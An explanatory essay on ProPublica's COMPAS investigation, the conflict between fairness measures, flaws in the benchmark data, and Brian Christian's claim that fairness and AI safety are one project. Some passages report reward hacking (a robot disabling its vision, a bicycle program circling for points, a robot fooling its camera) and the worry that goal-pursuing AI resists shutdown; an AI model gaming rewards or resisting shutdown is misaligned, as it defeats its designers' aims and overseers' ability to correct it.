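# ProPublica's "Machine Bias" in the split between AI ethics and AI safety

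## What ProPublica reported, and the two communities concerned with AI's harms

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores criminal defendants in the United States on how likely they are to reoffend. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation that the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published on 23 May that year, reported that the program wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the finding. The dispute gave researchers in AI ethics, who study the harm that AI systems do now, their standard example. Meanwhile, a different group was forming under the name of AI safety, concerned with the dangers of far more capable systems, including human extinction. People in and around the two groups have since argued over whether they are working on one problem, as the writer Brian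 Christian holds, and whether worry about extinction draws attention away from people like the defendants COMPAS scored.

### COMPAS and the courts

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Tim Brennan, who taught statistics at the University of Colorado, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections program in Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989. They sold it to a Toronto conglomerate in 2011, and the company has operated as Equivant since 2017.

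The scores come from 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, and the other answers come from criminal records. The questions include whether a parent ever went to prison, how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, and whether the defendant agrees that "a hungry person has a right to steal". None is about race, but Brennan conceded to Angwin and colleagues that it is hard to build such a score without items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out makes the score less accurate. Each defendant receives several scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of any new offense and one for a violent offense. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In 2016 it kept the calculation secret.

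Courts use COMPAS scores for different purposes in different places. Broward County, Florida, adopted COMPAS in 2008 to help relieve its crowded jails, and judges there see the scores when they decide whom to release before trial. Wisconsin attaches the scores to the report that a judge reads before sentencing. Brennan has testified that he did not design the program for sentencing, and one of the Wisconsin cases in *Machine Bias* suggests why that matters. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defense had agreed on a plea deal in which the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail. Judge James Babler looked at Zilly's COMPAS scores, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. After hearing Brennan's testimony on appeal, Babler cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence originally if he had not had the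 COMPAS scores.

Wisconsin's highest court ruled on the practice in July 2016, seven weeks after ProPublica's article, in the case of Eric Loomis. According to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016), the court let judges keep consulting COMPAS but barred them from using it to set the severity of a sentence, and told them to explain that it was only one factor among many. This is a fine distinction for a judge to maintain, and other courts have worried about it too. An opinion from the Michigan Supreme Court (2021) noted that the state's corrections department had generally used risk assessment for its own decisions about programs and placement, and that letting it inform the sentence "seems consequential".

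American courts still use such scores in 2026. MacKenzie (2026) and the prosecutor David Wallace report in *AI Across the Criminal Justice System*, an issue of an American Bar Association magazine, that judges and probation staff increasingly encounter algorithmic risk scores in bail decisions and sentencing recommendations. They list the tools that ProPublica criticized among those in wide use. Chippewa County, Wisconsin, offers COMPAS to prosecutors and defense lawyers at any stage of a case, for decisions that include bond, charging and sentencing, according to its undated web page *COMPAS Assessment*. Equivant also sells a shorter revision, COMPAS-R, which adds up points in a way that the company describes as transparent. It is unclear how many courts use the older version, the revision or a rival's product.

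### How ProPublica tested the scores

ProPublica published its methods alongside the article, in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters chose Broward County, the area around Fort Lauderdale, because it is large, it uses COMPAS before trial, and Florida has strong open-records laws. A public records request to the sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. Because Broward uses COMPAS mainly for pretrial release decisions, they dropped scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people.

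To find out what these people went on to do, the reporters then downloaded around 80,000 criminal records, running up to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website. They matched the records to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Typing errors in the records produced some false matches. In a random sample of 400 cases, the reporters found that 3.75 percent were wrong.

For the definition of reoffending they went to Northpointe's own guide for practitioners, which describes the score as a prediction of a new misdemeanor or felony within two years. ProPublica therefore looked for a new arrest within two years of the score. It left out traffic tickets, arrests for missing a court date, and charges for crimes that predated the score. A defendant who committed a crime without the police finding out counts, on this measure, as someone who did not reoffend. After the reporters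 removed people with less than two years of follow-up, 7,214 remained. (Later critics found fault with how ProPublica put this sample together.)

COMPAS rates risk on a ten-point scale, but calculating an error rate requires a yes-or-no prediction. ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in these scores than in low ones. Below, "flagged as high risk" means a score of 5 or more.

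A program of this kind can go wrong in two ways. The false positive rate is the share flagged as high risk among the people who did not reoffend. The false negative rate is the share rated low risk among the people who did. ProPublica's counts give the following:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged as high risk | 805 | 349 |
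| Reoffended, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, flagged as high risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| **False positive rate** | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| **False negative rate** | 28.0% | 47.7% |

The program had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, compared with 349 of the 1,488 such white defendants. It had also given low scores to nearly half of the white defendants who reoffended, but to little more than a quarter of the Black defendants who did.

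The gap does not depend on ProPublica's choice of cutoff. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above, the false positive rates fell to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, a higher ratio than before. The score for violent crime showed the same pattern, with false positive rates of 38 and 18 percent. That score was also a poor predictor overall, since only one in five of the people it flagged were later arrested for a violent crime.

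ProPublica tested whether longer criminal records explained Black defendants' higher scores by fitting a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. Among defendants with the same number of prior crimes, the same age and gender, and the same later conduct, Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score. Age was the strongest factor in the model, with defendants under 25 two and a half times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a higher score.

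The article opens with two defendants who differed in age as well as race. Brisha Borden, who is Black, was 18 when she and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, worth $80 together, in a Fort Lauderdale suburb and tried to ride them down the street. Her record consisted of juvenile misdemeanors. Vernon Prater, who is white, was 41 and had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. He had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS rated Borden high risk and Prater low. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics.

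The contrast is memorable and did much to make the article famous, but the article's argument rests on the table. The pair is weak evidence of racial bias because the reporters picked it out of thousands, and a 23-year age gap probably accounts for some of the difference in score.

The table also doesn't show how much time anyone spent in jail because of a wrong score. Angwin and colleagues found that people with higher scores in Broward were detained slightly longer before trial, but noted that these people may also be poorer and less able to pay bond. John Hurley, the judge who handled most of the county's release hearings, claimed he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. He had raised Borden's bond from the recommended $0 to $1,000, and Borden spent two nights in jail. He could not recall whether the score had influenced his decision.

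### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe told ProPublica in a letter that it did not accept the results or the claims based on them. In July 2016 it published a longer rebuttal by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Brennan. They argued that a COMPAS score meant the same thing whoever received it. ProPublica had started from what people later did and looked back at how the program had rated them. A judge at a bail hearing doesn't yet know the outcome, and needs to know how often people with a given score reoffend.

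ProPublica's own counts show that Black and white defendants whom the program flagged as high risk reoffended at similar rates, 63 percent of the 2,174 Black defendants and 59 percent of the 854 white defendants. Statisticians call the relevant standard predictive parity, which means that the same share of flagged people reoffends in each group. A related standard, calibration, is stricter because it applies to every score, not only to those on one side of a cutoff. A program is calibrated across groups if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in each group. If seven in ten Black defendants with a score of 8 reoffend, then seven in ten white defendants with a score of 8 should too.

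COMPAS met these standards only roughly. ProPublica found that Black defendants reoffended at higher rates than white defendants in every risk category. This helps Northpointe's case, since a program that overstated the danger from Black defendants would show them reoffending at lower rates than white defendants with the same score. ProPublica's one finding against COMPAS in this part of the data was that a high score was somewhat less informative about Black defendants. White defendants with high scores were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as white defendants with low scores, compared with 2.99 times for Black defendants, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Overall, COMPAS ranked people by risk almost equally well in both groups, but not very well in either. Given two defendants at random, it put them in the right order about 62 percent of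 the time.

The two sides were dividing the same people by different totals. COMPAS flagged 805 Black defendants who were not arrested again. ProPublica divided them by all the Black defendants who had no new arrest and got 45 percent, against 23 percent for white defendants. Northpointe's approach divides them by all the Black defendants whom the program flagged, which gives 37 percent, against 41 percent for white defendants. COMPAS therefore treats Black defendants about twice as badly as white defendants by the first calculation, but slightly better by the second.

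### AI ethics and AI safety

The people who took up this dispute most eagerly belonged to AI ethics, the research and advocacy community concerned mainly with fairness, accountability and the present harms of AI in use. They ask who is harmed by a system's mistakes, who can challenge its decisions, and whether anyone should be using it at all. The community predates *Machine Bias* and contributed to it. In The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021), Angwin recalls first encountering the term "risk assessments" in 2014, in a short primer by researchers at Data & Society, a research institute in New York. That same year, computer scientists held the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. It grew into an annual conference, now named FAccT, the field's best-known venue. Lawyers, sociologists, journalists and civil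 rights groups are as much a part of AI ethics as computer scientists, and much of its work appears in law reviews, reports and newspapers. Many of its cases resemble COMPAS. The Markup describes tenant-screening programs that attribute strangers' criminal records to applicants with the same common surname, and university software that rated Black students as high risk at up to four times the rate of their white peers.

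AI safety is the research community concerned mainly with keeping increasingly capable AI under control and preventing catastrophe. Much of its technical work is called alignment, which means making an AI system do what people want, though which people is disputed. Its members fear that a system far more capable than humans might pursue a goal nobody intended and resist attempts to stop it. The most extreme dangers they discuss are existential risks, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. These ideas developed largely outside academic computer science. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide audience. Technology entrepreneurs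 and donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, funded much of the early research. This research appeared in books, institute reports and posts on the web forum LessWrong, but later work has moved toward machine-learning conferences and AI companies' own publications.

An early step in that direction came on 21 June 2016, four weeks after *Machine Bias*, when Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues released *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The researchers worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and Amodei and Olah later helped found the AI company Anthropic. They wanted to replace talk of superintelligence with problems that engineers could study in the machine learning systems of the time. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behavior that a system's designers did not intend, and used an imaginary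 cleaning robot as their example.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed five lines of research. The first was avoiding side effects, since a robot told only to clean quickly may knock over a vase in its way. The second was reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing the job, as when a robot rewarded for seeing no mess disables its vision. Scalable oversight concerned tasks that people cannot practically check at every step. For example, a robot should throw out candy wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask the owner about each object. Safe exploration meant letting a system try new things without disaster, so that a robot experimenting with ways to mop never puts the mop in an electrical outlet. The last problem, distributional shift, arises when a system meets conditions unlike those it learned from, such as when a robot trained in offices is sent to clean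 a factory.

No defendant appears in these examples, and no group of people fares worse than another. Near its end, the paper does list fairness, along with privacy and security, among several related problems that other researchers had already begun to study.

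## How COMPAS became the standard example of unfair AI

Northpointe and ProPublica had both calculated correctly, and within five months of *Machine Bias* several researchers had shown how that was possible. When two groups reoffend at different rates, a risk score that meets Northpointe's standard will almost always fail ProPublica's. The case was now a mathematical problem as well as a news story, and ProPublica had already published the data needed to work on it.

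### Why the two standards conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the conflict from one equation:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend, so predictive parity means PPV is the same in both groups. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

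The equation follows from counting. The program flags a share 1 − FNR of the people who reoffend. Multiplying the number of these correct flags by (1 − PPV) / PPV gives the number of mistaken ones. The factor p / (1 − p) appears because the false positive rate divides the mistaken flags by the number of people who do not reoffend, and a group with a high base rate has proportionally fewer of them.

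Suppose a program scores two groups of 1,000 people each, and 50 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second reoffend. In both groups, 60 percent of the people it flags reoffend, and it fails to flag 40 percent of those who reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend, flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Do not reoffend, flagged | 200 | 120 |
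| **False positive rate** | 40% | 17% |

In group A, the program correctly flags 300 people. Because they must make up 60 percent of everyone it flags, it also wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend. In group B, it correctly flags 180 people and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 who do not reoffend. The program is equally reliable in both groups by Northpointe's standard, but someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

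In ProPublica's data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Because these base rates differed, a program with equal PPV had to have either unequal false positive rates or unequal false negative rates, although its designers could choose which. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white one, while holding PPV at the white level, would make the program miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who reoffended, compared with the 28 percent COMPAS missed. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to give up equal PPV and use a different cutoff for each group.

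*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related theorem about scores that are probabilities, with no cutoff. It set three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who do not reoffend. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. Even meeting them approximately requires one of those exceptions to hold approximately. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge's estimates.

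In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) showed that a score's total unfairness depends partly on its accuracy. If a score is calibrated for the population as a whole, though perhaps not for each group, the weighted sum of its net violations of the three conditions equals its mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how differently the two groups reoffend. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can therefore only move unfairness from one condition to another. COMPAS ranks defendants only moderately well, so it has more unfairness to distribute than a more accurate score would.

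Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, points out that Hunter and Schmidt had already described the conflict in a 1976 article on test bias, and that the recent literature had largely ignored such work. So the mathematics can't be the whole reason COMPAS became famous.

### Public data and a receptive audience

ProPublica posted its data online, and researchers began testing their own methods on it. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to June 2021 and found that 81 used the COMPAS data. Only one dataset was used more often, in 118 articles. The share is higher among papers that propose ways to reduce bias. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) counted COMPAS in 166 of the 324 such papers that included experiments, or 51 percent. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and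 When They Harm* (2026) still names it among the three datasets that researchers use most often.

The most popular dataset, Adult, comes from a 1994 census survey and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, a task Fabris and colleagues call contrived. The COMPAS data involved a real decision about people's liberty, recorded each defendant's race, and had base rates that differed between groups. Researchers need such a difference to show that a fairness method has an effect.

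Many papers that use the data do not study COMPAS. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026), for example, leaves out the COMPAS score and trains new models to predict reoffending from seven facts about each defendant, such as age and number of prior offenses. Such papers use the Broward data as a standard test for new methods.

Academic publishing reinforced the habit of using COMPAS. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes how authors at machine learning conferences sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment that reviewers want, so they use any free dataset about people that includes demographic labels. Once an influential paper has used a dataset, later authors risk rejection if they leave it out.

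Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning and then moved on to other subjects. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2026), he tries to explain why computer scientists, legal scholars, journalists and civil rights groups all took up the idea. Computer scientists could work on a clean technical problem without dealing with the courts and jails. Legal scholars found new puzzles under well-established discrimination law. Journalists had a story that readers grasped at once, because discrimination triggers moral intuitions in a way that a missing right of appeal does not. Civil rights groups could draw attention to old inequalities, and bias is easier to measure in one central program than in the scattered decisions of many officials.

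Companies found fairness much less threatening than calls for systemic reform. According to Narayanan, they decided to co-opt the movement and watered down its criticisms into vague principles they could satisfy with technical adjustments. Vendors of hiring software now advertise that their products have passed bias audits, though Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders check whether its product predicts job performance.

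This is one former insider's interpretation, and he admits that it is a broad generalization. But it fits a fact that the counts of papers don't explain, which is that the public's view of COMPAS barely changed while researchers spent years debating whether unequal error rates even matter. As Narayanan puts it, the disparities "seemed to speak for themselves".

### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

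Long, a philosopher, thinks unequal false positive rates do not by themselves show unfairness. He imagines an instructor grading two sections of a course. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and in Section 2 the numbers are reversed. When the instructor gives a B, she is right 80 percent of the time in both sections. She gives 10 Bs in Section 1, two of them wrongly, and 20 in Section 2, four of them wrongly. The false positive rate, the share of A papers that get a B, is therefore 10 percent in Section 1 (two of 20) and 40 percent in Section 2 (four of 10).

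Filbert, a student in Section 2 whose A paper got a B, complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the instructor would have applied the same rubric to the same paper, and a B would have carried the same 20 percent risk of error. Long argues that if a higher false positive rate gives the members of a group no reason to prefer being in the other group, it gives them no grounds to call the procedure unfair.

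Long also imagines a county that gives cash to everyone at high risk of rearrest, so that a high score brings a benefit. Equalizing the false positive rates would then require a higher risk threshold for Black defendants, and some of them would get nothing while white defendants at the same risk were paid. Long takes this as a sign that equal false positive rates seemed attractive in the COMPAS case only because they happened to favor the disadvantaged group.

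Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues made a related point in a 2016 Washington Post article, *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*. They found that among defendants with a score of 7, 60 percent of white defendants and 61 percent of Black defendants reoffended. Closing the gap ProPublica reported would require giving white defendants higher scores than equally risky Black defendants, which the researchers considered a violation of equal treatment.

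The opposing argument focuses on the people harmed by mistaken scores. Chouldechova considered a court that gives a harsh penalty to everyone with a high score and a lenient one to everyone else. Among defendants who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants is the gap in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If a high score meant a year in jail and a low score meant none, ProPublica's rates imply that Black defendants who were not rearrested would have spent about 11 weeks longer in jail, on average, than white ones. Like ProPublica, Chouldechova found that longer criminal records do not fully explain the gap between the groups. Elzayn and Goldin call the principle behind such worries horizontal equity, which means that people who are alike in the respect that matters should be treated alike.

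The dispute is about whether two people who will not reoffend are "alike" when a court decides whether to release them. Long grants that if the court knew who would not reoffend, it would owe all of them the same chance of release. But a court has only estimates of risk, and he thinks fairness means treating people properly given those estimates.

Filbert's case is a less certain guide to COMPAS than it looks, though, because his paper would have been the same in either section, while a Black defendant's arrest record might well have been different if the police had treated him as they treat white people. Bao and colleagues cite Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who took three past arrests as a sign of real trouble in a white man but, in a Black man, only as a sign that he had been living in the city. Long accepts much of this. He thinks COMPAS scores are probably miscalibrated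 as a measure of crime, as opposed to arrests, and that this miscalibration is what should be corrected.

Long's argument is therefore strong against a rule that every program must have equal false positive rates, but much weaker against using the rates as a warning. He allows that a large gap can be a symptom of underlying injustice, and that needless detentions may do more damage when they are concentrated in one community. Narayanan and his co-authors likewise treated all fairness measures as diagnostics rather than constraints to satisfy. Corbett-Davies and colleagues defended calibration but still wanted courts to act on ProPublica's finding. They suggested changing the consequences of a high score, for instance by replacing money bail with electronic monitoring so that no one goes to jail unnecessarily.

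### Problems with the data

Researchers used ProPublica's files for three years before Matias Barenstein, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission working on his own account, found a mistake in them. He noticed it when he plotted the dates on which defendants were scored. ProPublica's records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. The reporters removed people scored after that date if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, counted 998 people wrongly kept, who inflated the number of two-year reoffenders by 44 percent. Removing them lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1 to 36.2 percent.

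The correction changes some of the disputed figures a good deal and others hardly at all:

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds. The mistake added only people who reoffended, so it did not affect the false positive rates. It barely changed the false negative rate because the extra reoffenders had much the same scores as the others. The correction does weaken Northpointe's argument, since its analysts had used the same files and missed the same error. In the corrected data, about half of the white defendants whom COMPAS flagged were not arrested again, and the difference in positive predictive value (PPV)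 between the groups grows from four percentage points to six.

Barenstein thought the mistake might have limited practical importance, and there is no reason to think it affected COMPAS itself. It matters more to researchers who train models on the files, and many have not corrected for it. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) describes COMPAS and its other test datasets as needing no additional cleaning. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, 47 percent of the people in the test stream reoffend, which is close to the uncorrected rate for Black and white defendants combined.

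Bao and colleagues object to the benchmark more broadly, partly because it relies on arrests. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If officers patrol some neighborhoods more heavily than others, the errors in the arrest data differ by race, and no one has a true record of offending to correct them with. A model that looks fair on the COMPAS data can therefore be unfair to the people it is used on. The data also contain little information about what judges do with a score, and judges often ignore it.

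Using the data out of context has led to some odd experiments. One of the paper's authors had reviewed several manuscripts that treated a prediction of high risk as the outcome a defendant would want, because "high risk" was the positive label in the file. Fabris and colleagues also raise a privacy concern, since the files contain criminal histories alongside obvious identifiers that let anyone work out who the defendants are.

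Bao and colleagues advise researchers to stop using COMPAS as a generic example and to try well-designed simulations if they have no suitable data. The response has been mixed. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) avoids the dataset. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticisms but still uses it to compare a new method with earlier results on the same data. This is a reasonable defense, but it also keeps COMPAS in use as a benchmark, because later papers will need to make the same kind of comparison.

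There is evidence that even the technical comparisons are unreliable. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that each group's error rates varied widely among individual models trained on the COMPAS data. Combining the predictions of many models shrank the gap in false positive rates to between 1.8 and 3 percentage points. These results suggest that some of the unfairness researchers have reported removing from their own models was due to which model they happened to pick. They do not affect ProPublica's finding, which concerned the scores Northpointe sold.

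### A COMPAS without the racial gap

Narayanan's deepest objection would apply even if the data were perfect. He asks whether it would be just to use COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. A court that detains a defendant because of a risk score jails them to prevent a future crime, before convicting them of the one they are charged with. Legal theorists call this "precrime", and some argue that it fails to respect people as responsible agents who might choose not to offend. Defendants may also be unable to understand or challenge a score. These complaints concern what the state owes every defendant, so comparing error rates between groups can't settle them. Narayanan takes no side on precrime, but he thinks the focus on disparity displaced the debate about it.

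He calls it a category error to ask whether an algorithm is fair, because fairness belongs to the whole system that makes the decision. When Kentucky introduced risk assessment, for example, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did. The scores did not cause this disparity, so an audit of the algorithm alone would have missed it.

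One reply is that a judge who decides on bail without a score still has to guess who will reoffend, and Chouldechova cites a large body of research in which statistical tools tend to be more accurate than professional judgment. Narayanan himself describes a simulation, published by Kleinberg and colleagues in 2018, in which an algorithm could have cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime, while also reducing racial disparities. That is a large benefit for people who would otherwise be in jail, whether or not it is right to detain people for crimes they are predicted to commit.

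But the simulation doesn't establish how dangerous a person must be to justify detention. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various lengths of time in jail. The respondents considered even short stays in jail so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify them. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk assessment tool can identify people who are that dangerous. Narayanan acknowledges that other methods might give a different threshold. Long argues that ProPublica chose the wrong measure of fairness, but he also writes that abolishing most pretrial detention is plausibly the fairest option.

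## Is a biased risk score an alignment problem? Brian Christian's argument

Researchers in AI ethics mostly argued about what COMPAS did to defendants and how courts should respond. The writer Brian Christian saw the case as an early example of a larger problem, in which people train a system and it behaves in ways they neither wanted nor foresaw. In *The Alignment Problem* (Christian, 2020), he attributes the same problem to game-playing programs that exploit their scoring rules and to future AI that people might be unable to control.

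### The book and its readers

Christian began full-time work on the book in 2016, the year both *Machine Bias* and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, and interviewed about 100 people. The book has three parts. "Prophecy" covers programs that classify and predict, including COMPAS and a Google image classifier that labeled Black people as gorillas. "Agency" covers reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn rewards. "Normativity" covers attempts to get machines to learn what people want, for example by observing their behavior. Christian presents the critics' case against COMPAS first, the case for it some pages later, and then the proofs that the two sides' standards conflict.

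Christian explained his purpose in Wiblin and Harris's *#92* (2021), a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a careers organization linked to effective altruism. He had started with a hunch that the fairness and AI safety research agendas "were really part of the same project", because both were trying to make machine learning systems do what people want, whether the system was a parole classifier with six parameters or a language model with 100 billion. About half the people he talked to agreed and half disagreed. Dario Amodei, first author on "Concrete Problems", told him that the problems were closely related even at a technical level.

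Christian deliberately put the present-day cases first. He called them an "on-ramp" for readers who had never thought seriously about AI safety, and an "intuition pump", an example that makes a further conclusion easier to believe. Someone who accepts that a program trained on the wrong data can send a person to jail may more readily believe that worse is coming. This is a sensible way to teach, but it would work on readers even if the two problems were only loosely alike, so its success is not evidence for the hunch.

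Christian's argument succeeded with some skeptical readers. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed *The Alignment Problem* on his blog, Bayesian Investor, in 2021, wrote that he had initially distrusted the book's focus on existing AI, because most writers who share it miss the scale of the catastrophe that very capable systems could cause. He came to respect the book for prompting readers to wonder whether today's mistakes are "the tip of an iceberg", though he couldn't tell how serious Christian thought the threat was.

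Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, enjoyed the book mainly as intellectual history. In his review, *The Alignment Problem* (Shah, 2020), he lists COMPAS among the current problems of machine learning, but says the final part "delves much more deeply into the alignment problem". Robert Wiblin skipped the first third of the book when he interviewed Christian for 80,000 Hours. He had prepared questions about it, but was short of time and thought his listeners might know the material from the news. So some of the book's keenest readers in AI safety treated COMPAS as an introduction to the subject rather than as part of it.

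Other authors had written about one side or the other. Christian said that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) had each pulled the fire alarm for its own community, and he wanted to write about what researchers did next. Hannah Fry's *Hello World* (2018) discusses both driverless cars and predictive policing, which is closely related to risk scoring. O'Neil praised Christian's book for its survey of the fairness community, but this doesn't show that she considers fairness and safety one project.

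### Arrests, rewards and goals

Christian told stories and avoided arguing point by point, because he hoped to persuade people "by osmosis". Readers therefore have to put the argument together themselves. It goes roughly like this:

1. The designers of a risk score and of an advanced AI both substitute something they can measure for what people want.
2. The substitute and the real aim come apart for the same reasons in both cases.
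3. The same tools, such as methods for seeing how a model reaches its answers, help with both.
4. Fairness and safety researchers are therefore working on one project.

COMPAS involves a substitute, because its data record arrests rather than crimes. Christian's interview includes a close parallel from reinforcement learning. In the 1990s, Danish researchers wanted a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. The program would rarely have reached it by chance, so they also gave it points for making progress. They didn't subtract points when it moved away, and the program learned to ride in circles as fast as possible, earning points on half of every lap.

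The important difference is that the bicycle program changed its behavior to earn more points, whereas COMPAS only turns a questionnaire and a criminal record into a number. It pursues no goals and cannot resist correction, so a county that dislikes the scores can stop using them. AI safety researchers worry about systems that might try to prevent this, because a system pursuing a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off.

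Christian's best reply is that the pursuit need not happen inside the machine. He regards GDP and quarterly profits as measurable substitutes that whole societies pursue, and he calls climate change an alignment problem because nobody put sea level into the formula. On this view, the court and the software together pursue the substitute in Broward County. He also worries about models that change the world until it fits them. His example is a self-driving car that can't recognize jaywalkers and hits them, until people stop jaywalking. A risk score could have a similar effect if jailing people made them lose their jobs and homes, and so made them more likely to reoffend.

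This reply saves the comparison but makes it very broad. If GDP is an alignment problem, then so is almost any badly chosen target, and COMPAS has no closer connection to advanced AI than a school's exam results do.

### Whose aim COMPAS failed

Wiblin raised a different objection to the climate example. He said everyone can see that maximizing profit harms the climate, and that the harm continues because some groups benefit from it, not because people lack the technical knowledge to stop it. Christian called this "totally fair".

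The objection is even stronger against COMPAS. The Danish researchers did not want a bicycle that went in circles, whereas COMPAS arguably did roughly what Northpointe intended, which was to predict new offenses with scores that meant the same thing for Black and white defendants. The conflict was therefore between the company's aim and the interests of the people it scored. Better engineering could not have removed this conflict, since the two sides' standards are almost always incompatible when base rates differ.

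One could answer that Wisconsin used COMPAS for sentencing, which Brennan had not designed it for. But officials made that choice, and it did not change how the program behaved.

A better answer is that alignment involves more than the maker's wishes, because researchers also have to decide whose wishes count and what to do when they conflict. McCluskey took this from the book's treatment of fairness, writing that people who try to turn fairness into exact criteria discover that their intuitions conflict. Christian had planned a tenth chapter on how to deal with conflicting values but ran out of time and space. In the interview he pointed to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences, which has impossibility results of its own. COMPAS is an alignment problem in this broader sense, but it belongs to the part that Christian left for later, and it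 does little to support his comparison with machines that misunderstand their instructions.

### What the data leave out

The claim about common causes holds up better, and the book's best evidence for it comes from medicine. Rich Caruana and a colleague were building models to identify low-risk pneumonia patients who could be treated at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were low-risk. The pattern in the data was real, but it existed because doctors considered asthma so dangerous that they hospitalized these patients immediately, often in intensive care. A hospital that followed the model would have withheld the treatment that was keeping them alive.

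Arrest data have the same weakness as the pneumonia records. They reflect what the police did as well as what defendants did, just as the pneumonia records reflected what doctors did as well as how sick the patients were. Christian describes a similar failure in a robot at OpenAI that was supposed to move an object to a certain point but instead moved it to where it looked correct from the camera's angle. In all three cases, the system learned from a record that left out something its users cared about.

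Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *What Is AI Safety?* that when today's language models produce hate speech or instructions for making bombs, the cause is the same: what was in the text they learned from. The two philosophers also think that many of the catastrophes safety researchers describe, such as AI undermining democracy, are larger versions of harms that others already study.

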